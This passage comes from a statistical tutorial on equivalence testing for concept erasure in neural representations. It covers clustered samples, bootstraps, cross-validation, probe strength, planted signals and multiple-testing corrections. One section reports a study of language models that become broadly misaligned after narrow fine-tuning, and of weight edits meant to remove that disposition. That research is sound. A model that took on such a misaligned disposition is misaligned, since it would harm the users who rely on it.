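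| Within-person correlation | Equivalent independent posts | Standard error | A probe with 52% true accuracy passes the uncorrected test | A perfect eraser passes the corrected test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 0.79 pp | 5% | 62% |
| 0.05 | 2,760 | 0.95 pp | 8% | 35% |
| 0.2 | 1,430 | 1.32 pp | 14% | never |
| 0.5 | 730 | 1.85 pp | 17% | never |

More posts by the same people help only up to a point. As m grows, the equivalent number of independent posts approaches a limit of 2,000, which is the number of people divided by ρ. This researcher needs the equivalent of about 5,350 independent posts for an 80% chance of passing a perfect eraser, and so needs more people. About 1,500 people with ten posts each would be enough.

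Unequal numbers of posts per author reduce the effective sample size further. The m in the formula must then be the sum of the squared post counts divided by the total number of posts, which gives prolific authors more weight. If 40 people wrote 55 posts each and 360 wrote five each, the average is still ten, but m is 32.5. The design effect rises to 7.3, and the 4,000 posts are equivalent to about 550 independent observations.

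To estimate ρ, the researcher can compare the variation between people with the variation within them. For equal groups, the usual estimate is

ρ = (B − W) / (B + (m − 1)W)

where W is the average variance of the right and wrong answers (scored 1 and 0) within a person, and B is m times the variance of people's average accuracies. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses an estimate of this kind on a benchmark with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. With about 860 questions per subject, even a correlation of 0.01 would give a design effect of 9.6, so a correlation that looks negligible can matter a great deal in large groups.

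The correlation, ρ, has to be estimated from the quantity being tested. Noonan (2026), in *The Exceedance Design Effect*, scored 11,873 reading-comprehension questions with a language model and found almost no correlation between scores for questions about the same paragraph (−0.003). When Noonan recorded only whether each score was above the 90th percentile, the correlation was 0.064. Similarly, ρ for a test of accuracy cannot be estimated from the probe's raw scores. A limit on how many women the probe flags at a strict threshold also needs its own estimate of ρ.

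### Shared templates and long texts

Researchers often build test sentences by inserting words into templates, such as "The [occupation] said that she was late". Forty templates and 100 occupations make 4,000 sentences. If a probe's answers within a template have a correlation of only 0.05, the design effect is nearly 6, and the sentences provide about as much information as 670 independent ones.

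Prompts can also repeat unintentionally. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) examines surveys in which language models play respondents described by four demographic attributes. A survey of 500 respondents contained only 57 to 120 distinct prompts, and the models answered the same prompt almost identically each time. Resampling prompts instead of respondents made the typical interval 2.27 times as wide. All 20 intervals still excluded zero, so the conclusions held. An equivalence claim would be less likely to hold, because it depends directly on the interval's width. Widening the interval for the 2,036 correct answers by the same factor would extend it to about 3 pp on each side.

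Clustering can occasionally reduce the variance of the accuracy estimate rather than increasing it. Suppose each template produces a pair of sentences that differ only in "he" and "she", and erasure makes their representations identical. The probe must then give both sentences the same label, so it gets exactly one of them right. The correlation within pairs is −1, the design effect is zero and the accuracy is always 50%.

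Tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process, come in much larger groups. If 4.2 million tokens came from 4,200 documents of 1,000 tokens each, a within-document correlation of 0.1 would make them equivalent to about 42,000 independent tokens. In Noonan's experiment with a document collection, about 1,000 rows of data from whole documents were equivalent to 217 independent rows for estimating a median and 621 for estimating a 95th percentile. The effective sample size of the same data can therefore vary with the quantity being estimated.

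### The cluster bootstrap

A researcher can also get a corrected interval without estimating ρ, by running the same kind of bootstrap as for AUROC on whole people:

1. Draw 400 people at random from the 400 in the test set, with replacement. To keep the classes balanced, draw the women and the men separately.
2. Take all ten posts by each person drawn. If someone comes up twice, count that person's posts twice.
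3. Calculate the accuracy on these 4,000 posts, using the probe's existing answers.
4. Repeat the first three steps 10,000 times.
5. Take the 5th and 95th percentiles of the 10,000 accuracies as the 90% interval.

Resampling individual posts instead would break up the groups and repeat the mistake. Ferrara resampled whole pairs of trials to get the standard error used for the equivalence bound for introspection.

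The standard error can also be calculated with a formula that *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends for benchmarks with groups of related questions. For every pair of questions in the same group, the formula multiplies their deviations from the average score and adds the product to the ordinary variance. When each person's posts form a group and everyone has the same number of posts, this is the same as treating each person's average accuracy as one observation. In the example, those averages have a standard deviation of 26.5 pp, and dividing by √400 gives 1.32 pp again.

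The researcher still has to decide what the clusters are. The questions in Noonan's data come from 1,204 paragraphs, but those come from only 35 articles, so even the paragraphs may not be independent. Resampling the largest unit that records share is safest. When two kinds of unit cross, as templates and occupations do, resampling one misses the dependence from the other. *SameFact* (2026), a study of how language models respond to safety facts, ran separate bootstraps over 43 template families and over 51 combinations of family and context. It also left out each family in turn. The main results held, and the only effect that changed sign was already close to zero.

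With few clusters, these corrections become unreliable. *GYROval* (2026) cites a conventional minimum of about 50 clusters and reports that with 11 to 20, tests at a nominal 5% level give false positives 8% to 12% of the time. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) obtained narrow intervals from a bootstrap over five datasets, but warns that they show only how similar those five datasets were. For small clustered test sets, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) proposes a Bayesian model in which each cluster has its own accuracy, drawn from a distribution around the overall accuracy.

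### An equivalence result that did not survive

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, shows how much the choice of unit can matter. The study concerns language models that become broadly misaligned after training on a narrow set of bad advice. One experiment tested whether editing a model's weights could remove its general disposition towards misalignment without removing its ability to portray a bad character.

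Nadaf extracted a direction associated with the model's disposition to prefer misaligned answers, removed the part it shared with the ability to portray a bad character, and deleted the rest from six of the model's weight matrices. Nadaf then measured the result on two sets of test rows. Each row compares the probabilities the model gives to a bad continuation and a good one. If the edit were selective, the preference for misaligned answers would fall more than the portrayal ability.

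It fell slightly less. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.334 to 0.139 standard deviations. This was inside the ±0.4 band that Nadaf had fixed in advance, so the result looked like a bounded absence, meaning evidence that any selectivity was smaller than the band.

Nadaf first calculated that interval as if every row were independent. But the 195 rows for misalignment came from 75 prompts, each with two or three alternative good continuations, and the 120 rows for portrayal came from 24 items, each in five framings. When Nadaf recalculated the interval with prompts as the unit, its lower end fell outside the band. Based on the row-level figures, widening the interval by about 27% would have been enough to cause this. The difference was still not significant, but the data no longer ruled out a difference outside the band, so Nadaf withdrew the bound.

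This kind of correction widens the confidence interval. A non-significant result stays non-significant because the wider interval still includes zero, but an equivalence result no longer holds if the interval extends past the margin. A claim of erasure should therefore state the unit counted as an independent observation along with the margin.

### Overlapping cross-validation folds

Suppose the researcher has no separate test set and divides 4,000 people, with one biography each, into ten folds. Each fold serves once as the test set while the other nine train the eraser and the probe. The ten residual accuracies average 0.9 pp with a standard deviation of 2.5 pp. Treating them as independent gives a standard error of 2.5/√10, or 0.79 pp. But they aren't independent, because any two training sets share 89% of their people.

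Nadeau and Bengio proposed a correction in 2003, which Benavoli and colleagues describe. It replaces the usual variance of the average, σ²/n, with

σ² × (1/n + n_test/n_train)

where n is the number of fold results, σ their standard deviation, and n_test and n_train the sizes of the test and training sets. For ten folds the bracket is 1/10 + 1/9, so the standard error rises to 1.15 pp. Using a t-distribution with nine degrees of freedom, the 90% interval runs from −1.2 to 3.0 pp. With this much variation between folds, even an average of exactly zero would fail with a 2 pp margin.

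Repeating the cross-validation with new random folds doesn't solve this. Ten repeats produce 100 results, and the naive standard error falls to 0.25 pp, as if the researcher had tested 40,000 people. The corrected standard error falls only to 0.87 pp, because the 1/9 term doesn't shrink with more repeats. In an example from Benavoli and colleagues, two classifiers differ by an average of 1.94 pp over 100 fold results, with a standard deviation of 1.58 pp. The naive t-statistic would be about 12, but the corrected one is 3.5.

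The Bayesian correlated t-test uses the same variance to give a posterior distribution for the true average. With the ten folds above, about 80% of the probability lies between −2 and 2 pp, compared with 92% for the 4,000 separate test people. Corani and colleagues state that the test assumes the fold results follow a joint normal distribution, with equal means, equal spreads and the same correlation between every pair. They set that correlation to 1/k for k folds.

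The correlation is the weakest assumption, because nobody can check it against the data. Nadeau and Bengio proved that no unbiased estimator of it exists, so they chose a plausible value for repeated random splits. Other researchers later applied that value to folds that don't overlap. If the true correlation is higher, the interval is still too narrow. A separate test set avoids the problem and is the better choice when there is enough data.

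### Repeated runs and probe seeds

A neural-network probe starts from random weights, so retraining it with a different random seed changes its predictions somewhat. Running five seeds on the same 4,000 people produces 20,000 predictions but doesn't add any people to the sample. If the probes' predictions mostly match, the standard error of their average accuracy stays near 0.79 pp, whereas a formula using n = 20,000 would give 0.35 pp.

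Some researchers instead treat each run's average as a single observation. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested whether encouraging language models to reason for longer helped them solve puzzles. Accuracy rose by 0.6 to 1.2 percentage points across 12 models. They ran an equivalence test on the averages of three runs, with a margin of 5 points, and it passed.

Agreement between the three runs is very weak evidence of how the models would do on other puzzles. The models always chose the most probable next token, so the runs differed only through small irregularities in the servers and computations. Bootstrapping didn't help, because three values allow only ten different resamples, and the lower end of a 95% interval is the lowest of the three.

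Guo and colleagues say that a stronger design would have compared the two conditions puzzle by puzzle on 5,000 puzzles, using a paired permutation test or McNemar's test, which counts the puzzles that a model solves under only one condition. This would have needed no further model runs, but they had not kept a record of which results came from the same puzzle, so they call their equivalence claim suggestive.

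A non-significant McNemar's test would not be enough to support an equivalence claim, but the same paired counts also give a confidence interval for the difference. If 10% of 5,000 puzzles had different results in the two conditions, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.45 percentage points (pp), and a difference of 1 pp would easily pass with a 5 pp margin. Anyone comparing two erasers should therefore save each probe's answer for each person.

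Variation between seeds still matters if the claim covers probes that someone else might train, and resampling test people does not capture it. When comparing separately trained models, Nadaf added the variance between seeds to the bootstrap variance. If the standard deviation between probe seeds is 0.6 pp, the uncertainty about one newly trained probe is √(0.79² + 0.6²), or about 1 pp. This includes only variation from the random start, and a probe trained on different people would vary more.

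### One eraser or the method

LEACE has no random seed, so running it again on the same records gives the same eraser. Repeated runs therefore can't be used to measure how reliable the method is. That requires fitting LEACE on new samples of people. Whether a study needs those samples depends on its claim.

| Claim | What stays fixed | What has to vary |
|---|---|---|
| This probe cannot use this eraser's output | Eraser and probe | Test people |
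| Probes trained this way cannot use this eraser's output | Eraser | Test people, the probe's training people and its seed |
| The method works on data like this | Only the procedure | All of these, and the people used to fit the eraser |

A hospital that releases one set of erased representations has to support the second claim, but doesn't have to show that LEACE would have worked as well on other patients. A paper that recommends LEACE to other hospitals has to support the third claim.

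An erasure method can pass an equivalence test on average even if some of its erasers exceed the margin. Suppose a researcher fits LEACE on ten separate samples and tests each eraser on its own 4,000 people. The residual accuracies average 0.9 pp with a standard deviation of 1.2 pp. The 90% interval for the method's average runs from 0.2 to 1.6 pp, so the method passes with a 2 pp margin. Sampling of test people alone would produce a standard deviation of only 0.79 pp, so the erasers themselves vary with a standard deviation of about 0.9 pp. If their true residual accuracies are roughly normally distributed, about one eraser in nine exceeds 2 pp, so a hospital would still have to test its own eraser.

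Separate samples are expensive to collect, so researchers usually refit the eraser within cross-validation, as He and colleagues do with five groups of patients. Each eraser is fitted on four of the five groups, so any two erasers share three of their four groups (75%). Five similar results from this design are weaker evidence about the method than five similar results from erasers fitted at different hospitals.

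## Covering stronger probes, several layers and several concepts

Retraining a probe with new seeds or on data from new people shows how much probes of the same kind vary, but an attacker can use a different kind of probe or collect more labels. An equivalence result applies only to the kind of probe the researcher tested and the number of labels used to train it.

A single probe's accuracy is a lower bound on the best accuracy that any probe could reach on the same representation. A 90% interval of 53% to 55% for one probe is therefore good evidence that an accuracy of at least 53% is possible, but an interval of 49% to 51% doesn't rule out another probe reaching 80%.

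### Different kinds of probe

He and colleagues found a gap of this size in their celebrity photographs. Across the 85 attribute pairs, linear probes had an average AUROC of 0.538 to 0.554 after LEACE, while neural networks with two hidden layers, trained on the same labels, averaged 0.863 to 0.903. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width and the classes are balanced, these correspond to accuracies of about 53% to 54% for the linear probes and 78% to 82% for the networks. A researcher who tested only linear probes, with a margin of 5 percentage points, would have concluded that the erasure had worked.

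LEACE's guarantee doesn't cover nonlinear probes, so the gap isn't surprising. But results also differ among nonlinear probes. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* reports results after nonlinear erasure on a dataset where the larger class makes up 50.1%. A neural network scored 52.9%, a support vector machine (which separates the classes as widely as possible) 56.0%, and a nearest-neighbour classifier (which copies the labels of the most similar training records) 57.3%. With a 5 pp margin, the network could pass while the other two exceeded the limit. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* reports a larger difference, with neural networks at chance and a support vector machine at about 80% on the same representation. The paper attributes the networks' failure to the difficulty of training them.

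A probe can also miss a signal because the signal is tiny. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, built small networks that compress 16 features into four numbers and then reconstruct them. In 30 of these networks, further training shrank one feature's contribution to the compressed numbers to about a hundredth of its size. Linear probes for that feature then scored an AUROC of 0.508, while gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it, scored 0.718. After a different kind of training, the scores were 0.511 and 0.722 respectively.

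One likely reason is that about a fifth of the inputs contained none of the other 15 features. For those inputs, the compressed numbers were exactly zero without the target feature and slightly off zero with it. When Samanta and colleagues added a little random noise, the trees' AUROC fell to about 0.50, so rounding a representation or adding noise to it before release might remove a leak like this. But they suppressed the feature by training and didn't test the trees on a representation edited with LEACE.

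More flexible probes are not always stronger. *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* (2026) tests whether image models still contain information that they were supposed to unlearn. Replacing a linear probe with a neural network raised the recovery score from 90.2% to 93.5% for one unlearning method, but lowered it from 88.1% to 87.1% for another. The paper calls its linear scores conservative, which is true when the aim is to show that information remains. When the aim is to show forgetting, a score that is too low makes the forgetting look more complete than it is.

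Some papers word their results more carefully. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026) removes identity from image representations with a linear edit, after which a neural network fails to recover it. The paper does not call this a nonlinear guarantee, because a more expressive model with enough data might succeed. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) compares erasers at equal linear leakage. It also uses nonlinear probes and probes within each class of the permitted task, but presents its main results as applying only to linear leakage.

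### Probes with too few labels

Even the right kind of probe can fail for lack of training data. Suppose women's and men's representations follow bell curves in d dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction and means a distance Δ apart. The best classifier assigns each record to the group with the closer mean, and is right with probability Φ(Δ/2). If the best possible accuracy is 55%, Δ is about 0.25.

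A probe has to estimate the means. A mean-difference probe takes n labelled records, half of them women, and uses the line between the two sample means. Each sample mean has an error variance of 2/n in every direction, so their difference has an error variance of 4/n. Over d directions, the squared length of the error is about 4d/n. The estimated difference therefore has a squared length of about Δ² + 4d/n, and only the Δ² comes from the real difference. The probe's accuracy is about

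Φ(Δ² / (2√(Δ² + 4d/n)))

With 768 dimensions and 1,000 labels, the error's squared length is 3.07 while Δ² is only 0.063, so the probe points almost entirely in a wrong direction and reaches 50.7% accuracy. With 100,000 labels, it reaches 54.1%.

| Labels for training the probe | Probe's accuracy when 55% is possible | Best possible accuracy at which the probe reaches 52% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50.7% | 58.4% |
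| 2,880 | 51.2% | 56.5% |
| 10,000 | 52.1% | 54.9% |
| 100,000 | 54.1% | 53.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 54.9% | 52.2% |

The second row gives the number of training records the probe received in the earlier split of 20,000 people. With that many records, the probe would have an accuracy inside the 2 pp margin even though someone who knew the right direction could reach 55%.

A larger test set makes this worse. The probe trained on 1,000 labels passes TOST about 45% of the time with 4,000 test people and about 95% with 16,000. Each pass is correct about the probe, whose true accuracy is only 50.7%, but a reader may mistake it for a fact about the representation.

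Researchers sometimes train a probe on more and more labels to see whether its accuracy is still rising. This reveals little when the leak is weak. Going from 720 to 2,880 labels raises the probe's true accuracy from 50.6% to 51.2%, and with 4,000 test people that increase is smaller than one standard error.

### Planting a signal as large as the margin

A researcher can find out what a probe would miss by planting a leak of known size. For a 2 pp margin, the steps are:

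1. Rescale the erased representations so that each direction has a standard deviation of 1 within each class, and pick a direction at random.
2. Add Δ/2 to every woman's value along that direction and subtract Δ/2 from every man's, where Δ = 2Φ⁻¹(0.52), or about 0.10. Someone who knew the direction could then reach 52% accuracy even if nothing else remained.
3. Train, select and test the probe again on the altered records, exactly as in the real analysis.
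4. Repeat this for many directions and several larger values of Δ.

People must still vary along the direction chosen for the shift. LEACE gives everyone the same value along the direction it erases, so even a tiny shift there would separate women from men perfectly and make the control far too easy.

To certify the representation itself, the procedure should declare erasure in at most 5% of runs with a planted 2 pp leak. With 2,880 labels, it would do so in about 60%. According to the formula, the probe's true accuracy on such a leak is only 50.2%, so the representation would pass almost as often as after a perfect erasure (62%). The pass rate falls to about 5% only when the planted leak allows 56.5% accuracy.

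The researcher can collect more labels, use fewer dimensions or limit the claim to attackers with at most 2,880 labels. The limited claim is reasonable for a hospital that shares data with a few small sites. It is weaker for a public release, because outsiders may collect more labels later. In every case, the report should give the smallest planted leak that the probe reliably found.

*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) reports such a limit for a negative result about 148 saved states of neural networks in training. It added a known signal at several strengths and reran the whole analysis each time. Detection became reliable only when the signal was about 7.7 times as strong as the one in the real data, so the paper makes no claim about weaker signals. The measured effect didn't rise steadily with signal strength. The weakest added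 signal lowered it from 0.161 to 0.142, so each strength is worth repeating several times.

*Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026), a study of brain recordings, distinguishes two uses of planted signals. A single strong signal checks that the code works, and a series of weaker ones estimates the probability of detection at each strength. Nadaf also set passing thresholds before looking at any real measurement. One test estimated the exponent with which a model's loss rises along a direction. For a planted direction where the loss rises as the fourth power, the estimate had to be above 3, and it was 4.00.

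Detecting one kind of planted signal does not show that a probe can detect other kinds. The shift in means above tests only for linear leaks. To test a nonlinear probe, the researcher can keep the means equal and make women's values spread about 9% more widely than men's along one direction. If the values are normally distributed, this difference in spread also makes 52% accuracy possible, but a linear probe cannot detect it.

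### Erasing shuffled labels

Planted signals show whether the probe can find a leak. If the probe fails on the real data, a sham erasure helps to determine whether the eraser removed the concept or the edit damaged the representation in general. The researcher shuffles the concept's labels, fits the same eraser to the shuffled labels, and then trains the probe on the real labels.

Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, ran this control on a model that processes images and brightness measurements of galaxies. They used LEACE to erase information about how spread out a galaxy looks from the output of the first of the model's 12 blocks. On 13,551 held-out galaxies, a linear probe's R² (the share of the variation it predicts, where 0 is chance) fell from 0.903 to about zero. After the sham erasure, R² was 0.902, so the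 loss was specific to the real labels.

The sham also helps to measure side effects. At the model's final representation, the probe's R² for redshift, which indicates a galaxy's distance, fell by 0.054 after the real erasure and by 0.011 after the sham. About a fifth of the drop could therefore come from removing any direction in this way. The remaining 0.043 may not all be due to the galaxies' spread, because the erased direction can also carry properties that correlate with spread. The sham used only one shuffle, so the size of its effect is uncertain.

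For the biographies, a sham eraser should leave the gender probe close to its original accuracy. If the probe also falls to chance after the sham, the procedure is faulty and the researcher cannot claim erasure. This control matters most for nonlinear erasers, which may rebuild the whole representation and can damage it in more ways.

### Other layers

The galaxy study also shows why passing at one layer is weak evidence of passing at the next. A new linear probe predicted the galaxies' spread with an R² of 0.909 immediately after the attention step in the second block, compared with 0.912 in the unedited model. The eraser had removed only what a linear probe could predict from the average over a galaxy's 585 tokens. The model could still use information in individual tokens, or nonlinear information, to make the spread linearly predictable again. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the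 model recomputes the erased signal or forms a different one.

If a hospital releases a single layer, it needs to test only that layer. But a researcher who claims that a model can no longer use a concept needs to test every later layer, and may have to erase the concept again at several of them.

An attacker who has several layers can combine them. In the first block of the galaxy model, a probe on the best of 12 attention heads (components that combine information from different tokens) gave an R² of 0.767 for the galaxies' spread, while a probe on all 12 gave 0.891. A researcher should also test a probe on all the released layers joined together. This makes the label problem worse, because joining 12 layers of 768 numbers gives 9,216 dimensions, and a mean-difference probe then needs 12 times as many labels as it would for one layer to find a leak of the same size.

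### When every probe has to pass

Suppose the researcher tests five kinds of probe and wants to claim that all five are within the margin. This is another intersection-union test, so each probe's test can use the full 5% level, just as each half of TOST can.

The actual error rate is often much lower. *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)* (2021), which covers experiments with several outcomes, gives the example of two independent tests whose null hypotheses are both true. At the 5% level, both tests reject only 0.25% of the time.

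Requiring every probe to pass raises the risk of failing a good eraser. With 4,000 people, one uninformative probe passes a 2 pp margin 62% of the time. If five probes' scores were independent, all five would pass only about 9% of the time. For an 80% chance that all pass, the researcher would need about 5,350 people for one probe, 8,400 for five and 10,900 for 20, such as five probes at each of four layers. Probes scored on the same people usually agree to some extent, so the added risk and the number of extra people needed are smaller than these figures suggest.

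*Multivariate Adjustments for Average Equivalence Testing* (2024) describes the same rapid loss of power in drug studies, especially when some outcomes vary a lot. It proposes adjusting the significance level to account for the dependence between outcomes, which makes the test more powerful than the ordinary procedure. For probes, testing more people is simpler if more are available.

A verdict of failure, by contrast, needs a correction for the number of probes. If the researcher will report a leak above the margin when any one of five probes shows it, each probe adds another chance of a false alarm. Testing each probe at the 1% level keeps the total risk of a false alarm at or below 5%.

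### Choosing the strongest probe

A researcher can keep the required sample smaller by testing only one probe. The researcher trains every candidate on the probe training records and keeps the one that scores best on the probe validation records. The researcher then runs the equivalence test once, on people whose records were not used to train or choose the probe. The required sample stays at about 5,350, but the claim covers only the chosen probe.

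Picking the probe that scores highest on the test set is safe for a claim of erasure, because if that probe is below the upper limit, the others are too. But it makes a good eraser look worse than it is. With 4,000 people, the best of five independent, uninformative probes would score about 0.9 pp above chance on average. *Obliviator* takes this approach and reports the maximum of ten probe runs. Choosing whatever gives the lowest test score, such as a particular step of the eraser's training, makes false claims of erasure more likely.

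Choosing a probe on validation data works only if there is enough of it. With 320 validation records, a probe with a true accuracy of 51% would outscore one with 55% about one time in six, assuming independent errors. He and colleagues had too little validation data for the chest X-rays to compare attackers among patients with the same diagnosis, because each validation set had only one to nine images that showed a tube but no pneumothorax. They therefore chose by the AUROC over all patients, as their plan specified, and sometimes picked logistic regression. On two of the three image models, using only the neural network would have given AUROCs of 0.723 and 0.731 among patients with the same diagnosis, instead of 0.671 and 0.648.

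After a good erasure, all the candidates score near chance on the validation data, so choosing between them is largely a matter of luck. Planted signals of several kinds are a better basis for the choice. If two candidates remain close, the researcher can test both and require both to pass.

### Claims about some of many attributes

CelebA labels 40 attributes in each photograph. Suppose a researcher tries to erase all of them, tests each at the 5% level and publishes a list of those that passed, with each entry a separate claim. If all 40 attributes were exactly at the equivalence margin, about two would pass by chance, and every claim on the list would be wrong.

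The researcher therefore has to limit the chance that the list contains any false entry, which statisticians call the familywise error rate. Holm's method does this without assuming that the tests are independent. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/40, the next with 0.05/39 and so on, stopping at the first one that exceeds its threshold. With four attributes and p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.2, the thresholds are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05. The method puts the first two attributes on the list and stops at the third, whose p-value is below 0.05 but above its threshold of 0.025.

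With 40 attributes, the first threshold is 0.00125. If an attribute is perfectly erased and the margin is 2 percentage points, the researcher needs about 11,600 people for an 80% chance of meeting that threshold. The thresholds for later attributes are looser.

| Claim | Rule |
|---|---|
| All the tested probes are within the margin | Test each at 5% |
| All 40 attributes are erased | Test each at 5% |
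| These attributes, out of 40, are erased | Apply Holm's method to the 40 p-values |
| These attributes, out of 40, are erased for every probe and layer tested | Take each attribute's largest p-value, then apply Holm's method |

He et al. combined the two rules as the last row describes. One of their hypotheses was that a variant of LEACE harms the permitted task less and that its leakage isn't higher by the preset margin or more. They took the larger of the p-values for these two claims, then applied Holm's method across 12 tests. On the photographs, the p-values for less harm were between 0.014 and 0.039, but the correction raised them to between 0.056 and 0.109, so the hypothesis failed.

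A bootstrap test needs enough resamples for its p-value to be able to stay below the significance threshold after correction for multiple tests. With 1,000 resamples, the smallest possible p-value is usually 1/1,001. Holm's method multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, so the smallest possible corrected p-value is about 0.04 with 40 attributes and 0.072 with 72, which is too large to pass at the usual 0.05 level. Zhang and colleagues used 10,000 resamples for 72 tests on the galaxy model, which lowered the smallest possible corrected p-value to about 0.007.

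## Checking published claims of chance-level probing

A reader can often run a rough equivalence test on a published score, even if the paper didn't. If a probe for a balanced concept scores exactly at chance on n independent test records, the reader can rule out, at the 5% level, a true accuracy more than about 82/√n percentage points (pp) above chance. This limit is 0.8 pp for 10,000 records, 1.7 pp for 2,400 and 4.7 pp for 300. If the probe scored above chance, the reader adds the excess to the limit.

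The reader also has to check how unequal the classes were, how the researchers trained the probe, and how they chose which version of the eraser to report, because these can matter more than sampling error.

### A half-point rule for chance

*MANCE* counts an attribute as erased to chance when a new probe's accuracy is within 0.5 pp of the majority baseline. The full method, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and then a second formula that removes the two directions along which the classes differ most in spread. It then makes 60 rounds of small edits. In each round, it uses a neural network trained to predict the attribute to choose which way to move each representation, and keeps only the part of that movement that lies in directions along which nearby unedited representations vary.

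The researchers tested it in 39 text settings (three concepts in each of 13 language models) and 80 image settings (40 facial attributes, each with two sets of control attributes). There are 2,400 test examples per text setting and 300 per image setting. The table shows what the half-point rule means at these sizes, for a balanced concept and a probe that gives both answers about equally often.

| | Text, 2,400 examples | Images, 300 examples |
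|---|---|---|
| Largest difference from the baseline that counts as chance | 12 answers | 1 answer |
| Standard error | 1.0 pp | 2.9 pp |
| How often a perfectly erased setting meets the rule in one test | 39% | 14% |
| 95% upper limit for a score at the top of the allowed range | 2.2 pp | 5.1 pp |

Under these assumptions, most perfectly erased settings would fail the rule. Yet when damage to a control concept was limited to 5 percentage points, MANCE++ passed in 34 of the 38 text settings that stayed within the limit, and in all 40 image settings with the least correlated controls. Good erasure alone wouldn't produce this many passes if the probes used both answers, but unequal classes and the choice of step can.

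The baseline for gender in the text settings is 53.9%. A probe that gives everyone the majority label always meets the rule, while an uninformative probe that guesses each gender half the time would average 50%, almost 4 pp below the baseline, and would almost never meet it. In ten of the 13 language models, the gender probe's accuracy after MANCE++ equals the baseline to the first decimal place, so these probes probably gave nearly everyone the same label. LEACE alone also matches the baseline exactly on 12 of the 40 facial attributes, including baldness, moustaches and double chins, which few people have.

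When classes are unequal and the leak is weak, a probe can also barely beat always giving the majority label. If a probe's normally distributed scores would give 52% accuracy on a balanced test set, the best threshold on a test set with a 53.9% majority baseline gets about 54.0% right, only three more correct answers in 2,400 than the baseline. The half-point rule would therefore miss a leak as large as the margin in the biographies example.

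In one pair of results, a probe missed a much larger leak. For the language model Gemma-3-12B, the gender probe scored 53.9% after LEACE, exactly the baseline, and 60.6% after the second formula. That formula only removes directions from LEACE's output, so it can't have added information about gender. An attacker with the LEACE version and some labels could apply the formula and predict gender equally well. The probe therefore scored at baseline after LEACE because it failed to learn, even though the information about gender was still there.

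The probe that evaluates MANCE++ is also weaker than the one that guides it. The guiding network has 512 hidden units and trains for 800 steps, while the evaluation probe has 128 and trains for at most 200. The data split leaves no separate records for training the evaluation probe, so it is trained on the same 7,200 examples as the eraser, which can hide a leak even when the test examples are new. After LEACE, these probes average 74.3% on gender. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* reports 98.6% after LEACE on BERT's representations of similar biographies, with about 260,000 biographies available for training. The different language models may explain some of this gap, but having 36 times as many labels probably helped too.

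*MANCE* describes its scores in the limitations section as "empirical measurements under a fixed probe protocol rather than guarantees". Its comparison of erasers is much better supported than its counts of settings at chance. In the text settings, probes averaged more than 18 pp above the baseline after LEACE alone and 0.0 to 1.6 pp above it after MANCE++, depending on the damage limit. Sampling error of about 1 pp can't explain that difference.

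The half-point rule can also be too strict on a competing method. After erasure with Obliviator, another nonlinear method, a probe for the safety concept in Mistral-7B scored 0.8 percentage points below the baseline. Under the rule, this doesn't count as chance, although it is less than one standard error from the baseline.

### Choosing the eraser's step on the test data

*MANCE* scores every round of editing on the test examples, discards the rounds that damage the control concept too much, and reports the remaining round whose probe score is closest to the baseline. It uses the validation examples only to decide when to stop training the probes. The reported score can therefore be the best of 60, chosen on the same test examples that are supposed to confirm it.

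Reporting the score closest to 50% makes erasure look better than it is. Suppose several rounds all leave a true residual accuracy of 2 pp. Sampling error and differences between the trained probes will put some test scores above 52% and some below, and the reported score will be the one with the most favourable error. The table shows how often that score would meet the half-point rule for a balanced concept with 2,400 test examples, if the rounds had the same true accuracy and independent errors.

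| True residual accuracy | One round | Best of 10 | Best of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 pp | 39% | 99% | nearly always |
| 2 pp | 7% | 50% | 98% |
| 3 pp | 0.7% | 7% | 35% |
| 4 pp | 0.03% | 0.3% | 2% |

The real effect is smaller than the last column shows, because all 60 rounds use the same test examples, so their errors are partly shared, and the early rounds usually leave too much information to be candidates. But even a few nearly independent tests make a 2 pp leak much more likely to pass. The ordinary confidence interval for the chosen score is also wrong, because it is valid only if the researcher picked the round without seeing the score.

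The damage limit has the same problem. The researchers measure the loss of control accuracy on the test examples too. Their strictest limit is 1 pp, about the size of the sampling error, so some rounds will meet it by luck.

The researchers select the round this way for every iterative eraser, so those methods are treated similarly. LEACE produces a single result and so doesn't benefit from selection, but selection can't account for a gap of 18 pp. To support a claim of chance-level probing, they could choose the round on the 2,400 validation examples and then score it once on the test set.

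### When 56% counts as chance

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* describes an accuracy of around 56% at predicting gender from BERT's representations of biographies as approximately random chance. Since 53.7% of the biographies are about men, this is about 2.3 percentage points above the accuracy of always guessing "man".

The paper gives the class shares but not the number of test biographies, so a reader can't calculate the confidence interval. With more than about 1,800 independent test biographies, an accuracy of 56% would lead an ordinary two-sided test to reject chance at the 5% level. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* uses almost the same collection and keeps 25% of its 399,423 biographies for testing, or about 99,900. If the paper being checked used a similar number, its 90% interval for residual accuracy would run from about 2.0 to 2.6 pp, which would be a small but precisely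 measured leak.

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* describes its results as "near-random levels". Its method, LEOPARD, learns which dimensions to keep so that the two groups' representations overlap as much as possible. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep. The table compares results from the two papers, assuming 99,900 test biographies for both. The last column converts each result to its equivalent on a balanced test set, assuming that the probe's scores follow bell curves and that it uses the best threshold.

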